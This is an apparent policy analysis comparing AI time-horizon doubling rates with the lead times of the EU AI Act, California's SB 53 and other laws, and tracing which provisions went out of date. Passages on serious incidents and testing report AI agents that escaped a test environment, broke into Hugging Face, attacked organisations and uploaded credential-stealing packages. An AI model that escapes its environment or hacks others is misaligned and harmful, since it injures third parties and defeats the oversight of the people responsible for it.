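The shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 suggest that progress sped up, and comparing successive leading models gives a rough idea of when. The first four horizons below are TH1.1 estimates, and the last is the working week that Faisal reports, taken as 40 hours.

| From | To | Days between releases | Days per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) | GPT-4o (5 minutes) | 426 | about 800 |
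| GPT-4o (5 minutes) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | 287 | about 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes) | Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | 273 | about 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes) | GPT-6 Astra (about 40 hours) | 283 | about 95 |

Horizons barely grew in the year after GPT-4, then grew very quickly from mid-2024. Since then the pace has varied without clearly rising. The differences between 80, 115 and 95 days mean little, because each figure depends on just two models, both with wide intervals. The slow first period explains why METR gets a shorter doubling time when it leaves out 2023.

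The main evidence for a more recent acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has sped up 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). The estimate is based on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR thought AI's own contribution to research had probably driven much of the speed-up, but cited no decisive evidence.

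Public models alone are weaker evidence of a speed-up. Mowshowitz accepts that one could read their scores as a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

If the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the index, then doubling the index's rate of increase would halve the time horizon's doubling time, for instance from 110 days to 55. METR's estimate of 3.6 months for public models shows no such drop. The two findings are compatible because Anthropic is one developer and some of its models were not public. Anthropic could have sped up while catching up with OpenAI, which would change its own rate much more than the rate at the frontier. The best ECI score from any developer rose steadily from September 2024 until at least the summer of 2026.

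Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI would have to help researchers for the pace of progress to double. Computing power was growing at roughly its old rate, so the speed-up had to come from methods improving about two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, effective labour must rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. Because the easiest discoveries come first, Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten times. Staff at Anthropic informally put it at about twelve.

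The square comes from assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. If labour mattered twice as much as computing power, the same speed-up would need only about three to five times the labour. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration, so it cannot be evidence that it did. The estimate from Anthropic's staff provides some independent support, though people often misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

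Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the finding as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that the resulting progress would keep accelerating. AI has already added a great deal of research labour without a shortage of computing power limiting progress, which is evidence against the view that such a shortage must cancel the benefit. The shortage could still start to matter later. Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the acceleration then stops.

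Records from a second company, OpenAI, also point to a speed-up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss on its own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown. Time horizons are not necessarily doubling seven times faster, because no fixed rule converts a fall in loss into longer tasks.

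Google DeepMind reported the opposite in October 2026. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it had found no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, which is hard to reconcile with the October report unless a lot changed in a few weeks. Google may also have automated less of its research than Anthropic, since people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes. In that case both companies could be right about their own progress, and the doubling time at the frontier would depend on which of them was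 ahead.

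## How many generations and doublings fit into one legislative cycle?

Between April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, and early December 2026, the length of task that the best AI agents can complete doubled about 12 to 14 times. OpenAI released three new whole-number models in that time, or 18 models if every named release counts. The Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems take effect in a year, and by then the total will probably be 14 to 18 doublings. California's SB 53 took just under a year to make, and in that time there were about three doublings and one new whole-number model from OpenAI.

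### The formula and the results

If *L* is a law's lead time and *T* is the interval between generations (or the doubling time), both in days, then the number of generations or doublings is

*N* = *L* ÷ *T*

When *T* is a doubling time, capability grows over the lead time by a factor of

*G* = 2^*N*

SB 53, for example, took effect 359 days after it was introduced. With a doubling time of 131 days, that is 2.74 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 6.7.

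The counts in the table are original calculations, not published findings. The table uses three of METR's doubling times: 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days for models released since 2023, and about 110 days from the November 2026 update.

| Law and end point | Days | Doublings at 196 days | Doublings at 131 days | Doublings at 110 days | OpenAI whole-number releases | OpenAI named releases | ECI records, any developer |
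|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, entry into force (August 2024) | 1,198 | 6.1 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 1 | 4 | at least 5 |
| AI Act, general-purpose model duties (August 2025) | 1,564 | 8.0 | 11.9 | 14.2 | 1 | 9 | at least 10 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk duties (December 2027) | 2,416 | 12.3 | 18.4 | 22.0 | 3 so far, about 4 in all | 18 so far, about 24 in all | 18 so far, about 29 in all |
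| AI Act, embedded high-risk duties (August 2028) | 2,660 | 13.6 | 20.3 | 24.2 | 3 so far, about 4 in all | 18 so far, about 29 in all | 18 so far, about 34 in all |
| Digital Omnibus, entry into force (July 2026) | 250 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| SB 53, application (January 2026) | 359 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| RAISE Act, application (January 2027) | 667 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 6.1 | 2 | 11 | 11 so far, about 15 in all |

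The doubling columns divide the whole lead time by a single doubling time. The release columns count actual releases. "So far" means by 5 December 2026, or by mid-August 2026 for ECI records. The totals for later dates assume the 2026 pace continues, with OpenAI releasing a whole-number model every 392 days and a named model every 56 days, and a new ECI record every 48 days. The record column starts with GPT-4 in March 2023, so it may miss some records from the AI Act's first two years.

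Counting the releases during a law's lead time works better than dividing that time by the typical interval between releases. OpenAI's named releases came a median of 96 days apart in 2024 and 2025, which would put almost four in SB 53's lead time. There were six, because OpenAI released several close together.

Small differences in dates can also change a count. Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply. If those duties had started a week later, OpenAI's whole-number count would have been two instead of one.

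### Why the recent rates don't fit 2021 and 2022

The 131-day and 110-day columns suit the Omnibus and the two US laws, whose lead times fall almost entirely in 2025 and 2026. They overstate the count for the AI Act, because both rates describe recent models and the Act's lead time began in 2021.

Doubling times of 131 or 110 days are too short to fit the models before GPT-4. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on METR's TH1.1 tasks. GPT-3 came out 1,020 days earlier. If horizons had doubled every 131 days in between, GPT-3's would have been about one second, and at 110 days it would have been a third of a second. METR measured it at 8.9 seconds, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's data. The fast rates would also make GPT-3 worse than GPT-2, the 2019 model it replaced, which had a horizon of two seconds according to *Measuring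 AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of METR's original paper.

Reinforcement learning, which developers used to train the first reasoning models in 2024, probably explains much of the change of pace. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, puts growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate still implies tenfold growth, so there is no clear sign of that slowdown yet.

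A better count for the AI Act uses a different doubling time for each period and adds up the results. From the proposal to the end of 2022 was 620 days, and another 1,434 days passed between then and 5 December 2026:

620 ÷ 196 + 1,434 ÷ 131 = 3.2 + 10.9 ≈ 14 doublings

The 196-day rate seems about right for 2021 and 2022, even though it comes from a period that includes some of the fast years. GPT-3's and GPT-4's horizons on the original tasks imply one doubling every 197 days.

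The same method gives 7.6 doublings by the Act's entry into force and 10.4 by the start of the duties for general-purpose models. With a constant doubling time of 110 days, the counts would be 10.9 and 14.2.

The doubling time since 2023 is uncertain. METR's interval is 107 to 161 days, which gives between 12 and 17 doublings by December 2026. The total is 12.4, near the bottom of that range, if we use about 210 days for the years before 2024, Greenblatt's slower rates for 2024 and 2025, and METR's 110 days for 2026.

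### Checking the count against measured horizons

The measured horizons provide a check that doesn't depend on a fitted doubling time. When the Commission proposed the Act, GPT-3 was still the leading model on METR's chart, with a horizon of 8.9 seconds. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. That is about 4,800 times GPT-3's horizon, or 12.2 doublings.

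The 12.2 doublings from GPT-3 to Opus 4.6 took 5.7 years. The Commission proposed the Act less than five years before Opus 4.6, when GPT-3 was nearly eleven months old. At 196 days per doubling, about 1.7 of the doublings came before the proposal. The count from the proposal to Opus 4.6 is 12.2 if we compare the best models available on the two dates, and about 10.5 if we follow the underlying trend and leave out those 1.7.

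With separate doubling times for the two periods, the predicted number of doublings between the same dates is 11.8, which is within that range. A constant doubling time of 196 days gives 8.9, which is below the range, while 131 and 110 days give 13.4 and 15.9, which are above it.

Neither horizon is exact. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so METR tested a substitute that OpenAI advertised as equivalent, and tested it only on the older TH1 tasks. GPT-4's horizon fell by 35% when METR moved to the newer tasks. If GPT-3's horizon had fallen by the same percentage, the count would be 0.6 doublings higher.

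METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 in several ways, and most of them lowered it:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public cuts it by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall comes from a few research engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks.
- Fitting other reasonable curves to the success rates cuts it by up to 35%. METR's usual curve assumes that a capable model almost never fails a very short task. Models sometimes do, and those failures flatten the curve and push up the 50% horizon.
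- Correcting for noise in the human times might cut it by around 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. The longest tasks in a noisy set are more likely to be overestimates, which flatters the most capable models.

Cutting the time horizon by 40% removes only 0.7 of a doubling. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these corrections, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction, which is one doubling. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to 11 to 15 doublings since GPT-3.

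GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours, which is 14 doublings above GPT-3's. A little over 12 of those doublings came after the proposal. Only the first 12.7 of the 14 lie below 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement on TH1.1, so the rest are less certain. Even a much longer horizon would add little to the total. Cotra guessed in March 2026 that agents would pass 100 hours on METR's kind of software task by the end of the year, and 100 hours is only 1.3 doublings above 40.

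When a New York legislator introduced the RAISE Act, the leading model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of one hour. Going from one hour to 40 hours takes 5.3 doublings. The recent doubling times of 131 and 110 days predict 4.9 and 5.8 doublings over the 640 days from the bill's introduction to 5 December 2026. The actual figure falls between the two, so the recent rates fit this recent law.

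### What is still a projection

Of the 2,416 days between the AI Act's proposal and its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, 362 remain. The duties for embedded systems are 606 days away. At METR's slowest and fastest doubling times, 196 and 89 days, there would be two to four more doublings by December 2027, or three to seven by August 2028. The total since the proposal would then be 14 to 18 by the first date and 15 to 21 by the second.

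The slow end of those ranges may be too slow, because progress has already outpaced the old trend. *AI Doubling Rate* started from a five-hour horizon in late 2025 and projected a doubling every seven months, which gave 40 hours in August 2027. GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon 11 months earlier. Similarly, the table's 12.3 doublings at 196 days each would take GPT-3's 8.9-second horizon to less than 13 hours by December 2027, but Opus 4.6 had almost reached that in February 2026.

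The estimate at the fast end could also be too low. If the whole frontier sped up twofold from now on, as METR estimates Anthropic already has, between six and seven doublings would fit into the 362 days.

Even an accurate projection might not mean much for very long tasks. Cotra argues that people can usually split a month-long software project into smaller parts, but that an hour of debugging is much harder to divide. Once agents can reliably complete 80-hour tasks, they might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, with some agents managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because splitting up a large project well is itself a long task. But if it works for many projects, the step from a one-month to a two-month horizon could be much smaller than from one hour to two.

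### Which choice changes the answer most

The number of releases depends most on the counting rule. From the AI Act's proposal to December 2026, OpenAI released three whole-number models and 18 named ones, a sixfold difference. If the count stops at August 2025, the difference is ninefold. Adding Anthropic's five whole-number models and Google's four raises the whole-number count to 12. The number of records also depends on how they are counted. It falls from 18 to ten if each record must beat the last counted one by at least two points.

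The number of doublings depends slightly more on the end point than on which of the table's three doubling times is used. The AI Act's count is 2.2 times as high at the embedded date as at entry into force, for all three doubling times. Shortening the doubling time from 196 to 110 days multiplies every count by 1.8.

The starting point matters even more for SB 53, where it changes the number of doublings almost fourfold. The transparency duties applied 177 days after Wiener added them to the bill, or 1.4 doublings at the 131-day rate. Counting from the introduction of SB 1047, which was vetoed in 2024, gives 694 days, or 5.3 doublings at the same rate.

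If we consider skills other than software work, the choice of doubling time matters more than any other. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured how well models answer questions without first writing out their reasoning. Across 43 benchmarks, GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of roughly three minutes, and the longest horizon has doubled about once a year since 2019. At that rate, SB 53 took one doubling, and the AI Act's stand-alone duties will take between six and seven, less than a third of the 22 in the table's fastest column.

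The recent speed-up may also be limited to certain subjects. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers and developers have concentrated their training. A fourth measure showed no acceleration, although Epoch had too little early data to be sure. A doubling time based on software tasks is a reasonable choice for SB 53, which is about the most capable models and catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. It is a weaker guide to the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or mark exams.

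The count might also be lower for real work, because there is a gap of about five doublings between METR's chart and Naam's figures for work inside OpenAI. The AI Act's count for real work is still 12 to 14 doublings if the gap was just as wide in 2021, but only seven to nine if there was no gap then. Nobody measured GPT-3 in this way, so we can't tell directly which count is closer.

Some doublings also represent less progress than others. Nguyen and Fithian found that among tasks that take two to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. That range covers almost four doublings, more than a quarter of those since the AI Act was proposed. The leading models passed through most of it between March 2023 and February 2025, while EU legislators finished the Act and its first prohibitions took effect.

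### Why the growth factor is so unstable

The 2,416 days to the AI Act's stand-alone duties give the following growth factors:

- about 5,100 at 196 days per doubling
- about 360,000 at 131 days
- about 4.1 million at 110 days

Starting from GPT-3's 8.9 seconds, these correspond to tasks that take a person about 13 hours, five months and five years of working time.

The number of doublings rises from 12.3 to 22.0 between the first and last of these, a factor of 1.8, while the growth factor becomes about 800 times larger. *N* is an exponent in the formula for *G*, so each of the 9.6 extra doublings multiplies the growth factor by two.

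The same disagreement about the doubling time changes the growth factor much less for a law with a short legislative cycle. For SB 53, the choice of rate changes the count by only 1.4 doublings, so the growth factor lies between 3.6 and 9.6. At the 131-day rate, raising the number of doublings by 10% multiplies the growth factor by 1.2 for SB 53 and by 3.6 for the AI Act's stand-alone duties.

An estimate of how many times more capable AI became while the EU made one law therefore depends mostly on the assumed doubling time. It is safer to quote the number of doublings, as a range. The growth factor is usable for laws that took a year or less, or where someone measured the horizons both when the process began and when it ended.

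### How fast would a law have to be?

A law applies within one doubling or one generation of its proposal only if its lead time is no longer than *T* (*N* ≤ 1). For one doubling, that limit is 110 days at METR's latest rate, 131 days at the rate since 2023, and 196 days at the long-run rate.

All the EU and US laws that created new duties exceeded even the 196-day limit, counted from formal proposal. Colorado's SB 26-189 came closest, at 245 days. SB 53's transparency duties would meet the 196-day limit if we counted only the 177 days after Wiener added them. China's generative AI measures, which needed no parliamentary vote, took 126 days, within both the 131-day and 196-day limits.

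Whole-number generations are less frequent. The median gap between one and the next at the three developers is now 383 days, which is longer than it took to make SB 53 (359 days), Texas's HB 149 (293), the Omnibus (250) or Colorado's SB 26-189 (245).

A new generation can still arrive when the lead time is shorter than the interval between releases. If a developer releases a model every *T* days and a legislator introduces a bill at a random moment, the chance of a release during a shorter lead time of *L* days is *L* ÷ *T*. For SB 53, that is 359 ÷ 383, or 94%, for each developer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released a new whole-number model before the law applied.

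Each of the three releases about one whole-number model a year, so a new one arrives about every four months. A legislature that wanted to finish a law before the next release would have four months at best, and often less, because it would rarely start on the day of a release.

The EU's ordinary procedure can hardly produce a law in the time between one named model release and the next. OpenAI's named releases now come about 56 days apart. The Omnibus, an urgent amendment with a fixed deadline, took 81 days just to get from political agreement to entry into force.

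## Did the laws go out of date, and how quickly were they repaired?

Parts of the AI Act were out of date before anyone had to obey them. The biggest gap was the lack of rules for general-purpose models. It took 976 days to fill, counting from ChatGPT's launch to the day the new duties applied. Two other gaps took about a year each to fill, and two more are still open.

Each starting date in the table is when the problem became hard to miss or when the flawed text appeared. In some cases, an earlier date would also be defensible. The last column uses METR's doubling time for models released since 2023.

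| Problem in the AI Act | Clock starts | Repair | Clock stops | Days | Doublings at 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules for general-purpose models | ChatGPT launches, 30 November 2022 | New chapter | Duties apply, 2 August 2025 | 976 | 7.5 |
| "Serious incident" defined only for AI systems | Act published, 12 July 2024 | Non-binding guidelines | 18 July 2025 | 371 | 2.8 |
| Outdated compute threshold | Experts call for a higher one, 10 July 2025 | None yet | 5 December 2026 | 513 so far | 3.9 so far |
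| No ban on AI that makes intimate images | Grok scandal, start of January 2026 | New ban | Ban applies, 2 December 2026 | about 335 | 2.6 |
| Unclear rules for models under test | Agents' break-ins disclosed, July 2026 | None yet | 5 December 2026 | about 140 so far | about 1 so far |

### Rules for general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk, and a spam filter was not. A model that could do both jobs, and many others, had no obvious place in this scheme. Emborg noted in Verfassungsblog that the proposal did not define general-purpose AI.

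A Council draft of the EU AI Act mentioned general-purpose AI as early as November 2021, and the position the Council agreed on 6 December 2022 had several articles about it. ChatGPT was too new by then to have been the reason for those articles, so *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the Institute for Law & AI, is only partly right to describe the Act's section on models as a response to ChatGPT.

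The Council's version, however, gave the Commission up to 18 months after the law entered into force to decide how the high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems. Parliament went further in June 2023 and put duties directly on the companies that develop "foundation models", its term for large models that others can build on.

In the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy argued that these companies should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final text kept binding duties but split them into two levels. All providers of general-purpose models must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, as The Star's *AI models with systemic risks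 given pointers on how to comply* (2025) explains.

Legislators needed 374 of the 976 days to agree on these rules. Formalities and the transition period took the other 602. OpenAI released eight named models between ChatGPT's launch and the day the duties applied. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before that day comply. Nobody has shown that the duties would have prevented a particular harm in those years, but regulators clearly lacked a right to information about the models.

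The duties are broad, so the Act relies on a code of practice to spell out what a company should do. The AI Office (2024), the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a consultation on the code in July 2024. Independent experts began drafting on 30 September and published the final version on 10 July 2025, 69 days later than legislators had intended and 23 days before the duties applied.

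Drafting the code of practice alone took 283 days, while the Digital Omnibus, a binding law, took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. A code of practice is therefore not necessarily quicker to produce than legislation, although this one had to cover much more new ground than the Omnibus did.

The experts who drafted the chapters on risk expected them to need updating. On the day of publication, they asked the Commission to set up regular reviews, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). Seven months later, codes of practice were among the items the Commission had "de-prioritised" for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It was unclear whether that ruled out any work on them that year.

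Formal standards could eventually replace the code, but the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Following the code does not give a company the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

### The compute threshold

The Act puts a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Capabilities are hard to measure, so legislators added the threshold of 10^25 training operations as a shortcut. Very few models had exceeded it when negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023.

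Training runs have grown since then, doubling every six months at the rate Kim uses, or tenfold in 20 months. At that rate, the threshold would have had to rise about 64-fold in the three years to December 2026, to roughly 6 × 10^26, to stay equally close to the frontier. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed it by the end of 2028.

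The threshold also misses gains from running a model longer when it answers questions, as Bengio and colleagues warned. They describe work done after a model's initial training as another growing source of improvement, but a recital of the Act counts fine-tuning and similar work before release as part of training. A company could run a model ten times as long on every question, and get much better results in mathematics or programming, without adding to the model's training total.

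An official quoted in 2025 by the law firm Pinsent Masons said that many models were probably above the threshold already, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less computing power. The growth of training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, but more efficient models are a reason to lower it or measure something else. The official wanted to adjust the number and add benchmarks of what models can do.

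Legislators had foreseen that the threshold would go out of date. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page requires the Commission to change it by delegated act "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period.

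The Commission has not used this power. The consolidated Act still had a threshold of 10^25 on 27 July 2026, 725 days after it entered into force, and the Commission's website still showed that figure in late November.

The drafters of the code had asked for a higher threshold, and so had France and Germany, which hoped to spare their own developers some of the duties. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. The Commission put a review of the threshold on its priority list for 2026, according to LexisNexis, but by April it had still not committed to an update.

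Its reasons are not public. Disagreement over whether to raise or lower the number may have played a part, and any increase would release some companies from safety duties at an awkward time.

So far the outdated threshold has probably done limited damage. The Commission can individually designate a dangerous model that falls below it, either on its own initiative or after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The provider of a harmless model above the threshold can argue for an exception. The most likely problems are extra work for developers well behind the frontier and an AI Office that has to watch more companies than it needs to.

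### What counts as a serious incident

Providers of models with systemic risk have to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, but the Act's definition of the term was written for AI systems. In the Act's vocabulary, a model is a component and a system is the product built around it. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
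- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

LawAI points out that legislators did not adapt this list when they added the chapter on models. The list covers hacking poorly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. The only listed harm that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face break-in is harm to property, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

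The European Commission had noticed the problem a year earlier. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model as a serious incident, and the code of practice has a similar rule. The Commission finished the guidelines 57 days after its consultation closed and 15 days before the reporting duty took effect.

This repair was quick, but it does not bind companies or courts. The guidelines set out how the Commission reads the Act, and companies choose whether to sign the code. LawAI finds the Commission's reading convincing because the purpose of the duty is to tell regulators about dangers they could not otherwise see. That reading also matters in practice because only the Commission enforces these rules, though a court could still prefer the literal reading.

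OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office but not a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, with hundreds of uploads. Some of these tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI suggests that doubts about the duty's scope may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident, though OpenAI could have had other reasons.

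Fast technical progress explains little of this mismatch. Legislators added one part of a law without updating another, much as Congress did with the ozone standard in Marchant's example. The rush to write a new chapter in 2023 may have contributed, but legislators did not change the definition when they had another chance with the Digital Omnibus in 2026.

### The ban on intimate images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to turn ordinary photographs of women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. The AI Act did not ban systems that do this. It required labels on deepfakes, which do little to help the person in the picture.

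A ban required new legislation, because the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts does not cover the list of prohibited practices. Legislators used the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had already proposed in November 2025 without such a ban. The Council and Parliament both added one to their positions in March 2026, within twelve weeks of the scandal. The ban became law in July and began to apply on 2 December, about eleven months after the events that prompted it.

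According to the law firm Cooley, the ban stops providers from selling a system whose purpose is to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also covers a general image generator if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. A business or public body that uses someone else's system breaks the ban only if it uses the system to make such material. Unlike the high-risk rules, the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market.

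Eleven months is fast for an EU law, but the speed was partly luck. Without the Omnibus, the Commission would have had to draft a proposal first, and Parliament and the Council would have had no August deadline.

The harm was also much older than Grok. An app called DeepNude, which made fake nude pictures of women, caused an outcry in June 2019, almost two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Counting from that outcry, the ban took nearly seven and a half years. Legislators could have included the ban in the original Act without knowing anything about later models. The technology made the images cheaper and more common, which probably did more to change legislators' minds than any new information about the harm.

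### Models that cause harm during testing

Much of the AI Act works like product safety law, where most duties begin when a product reaches the market. The Act does not cover research, testing or development on a model before then. That exemption made sense for software that could do little harm until somebody installed it, but an AI agent can reach other people's computers while it is being tested, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did.

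The Commission began enforcing the rules on models quickly. It gained the power to investigate and fine providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relaying Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)).

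*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. People who spoke to Bloomberg said a formal investigation could follow in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that the Commission has only asked for information and is still assessing the replies.

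Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission has a case. Some argue that the Act does not apply because both incidents happened during tests, which the exemption covers. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory and does not fit an escape from a laboratory well.

Bloomberg's sources suggest another route, which is to treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. LawAI makes a more detailed argument about OpenAI's case. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on public sale on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Some legal writers hold that a company must follow the Act from the time it starts developing any model it means to sell in the EU, although the Act can't be enforced until the model launches. Since an incident counts even if a model led to it indirectly,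 Sol's involvement would oblige OpenAI to report on the whole incident, including the internal model that did most of the damage.

That argument works only because a commercial model took part. If a company's agents were all internal models that it never planned to sell, the Commission would have to read the Act much more broadly. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may still cover models never released to the public. No court has ruled on the question.

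If its reading fails, the Commission cannot fix the problem itself. Delegated acts can change only non-essential parts of a law, and a law's scope is one of its most essential parts. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

### Provisions that lasted

Other parts of the AI Act have needed little repair. The 2021 proposal required companies to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious, and to label deepfakes. Those duties took effect on 2 August 2026, as planned in 2024. Between the proposal and that date, OpenAI released two new whole-number models, and chatbots went from a minor feature of company websites to products with hundreds of millions of users. This growth made the duty to identify a chatbot more important, and its wording still worked.

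A related duty, which requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, caused more trouble because it depends on technical methods that were still developing. Legislators gave existing systems extra time to comply. More than 180 organisations have signed a code of practice on marking and labelling, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

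The list of high-risk uses also remains relevant. The risk of AI treating job applicants or borrowers unfairly was already clear before newer models arrived, and legislators postponed the duties because standards and authorities were not ready. However, general-purpose models make it less clear who should comply. An employer who uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants can take on the legal duties of a provider, even though the chatbot's developer knows far more about how it works.

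These provisions are based on a use, a harm or something a company must disclose, while the compute threshold is based on a technical property that legislators hoped would correlate with danger. That correlation weakened as developers changed how they build models.

Broad wording lasts longer, but it leaves more decisions to others. Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, argues that the Act's concept of systemic risk builds uncertainty into the law instead of resolving it. Private actors then decide much of what the term covers. A vague duty can also look durable only because nobody has tried to enforce it.

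### California's two approaches

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, both define the models they cover by training compute. SB 1047's provisions on incidents and updates were arguably better suited to 2026 than SB 53's, although SB 53 is often seen as more adaptable because it mainly requires disclosure.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, at a cost of over $100 million | More than 10^26 training operations |
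| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm; be able to shut a model down completely | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents |
| Incidents to report | Events that demonstrably raise the risk of critical harm, such as a model acting in ways no user requested | Mostly events that have already killed or injured people |
| Updating the threshold | A state agency would have changed it by regulation every year | A state department makes yearly recommendations to the legislature |

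Newsom warned in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Yet SB 53 has the same compute threshold as the bill he vetoed, 10^26 operations. LawAI expects models trained with less compute than that to outperform today's frontier models in the near future. It proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their large models, whatever the size of the training run.

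SB 53's main duty should go out of date more slowly. A large developer must write its own safety framework, review it at least once a year and publish any important change within 30 days. The framework can therefore change with each generation of models without any action by the legislature, but its quality depends on the developer.

SB 53's incident rules were out of date within seven months of taking effect. An agent that escapes and hacks another company will often fall outside all four of the law's incident categories. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Another category requires a catastrophic risk to have caused harm on the scale of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The last covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception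 shows that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

Reporting duties can therefore go out of date too. SB 53 mostly requires reports after the harm they are supposed to help prevent. LawAI recommends a list of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, that companies would have to report whether or not anyone was hurt. SB 1047's definition was closer to this, although a company could still have argued about whether an event had "demonstrably" raised the risk.

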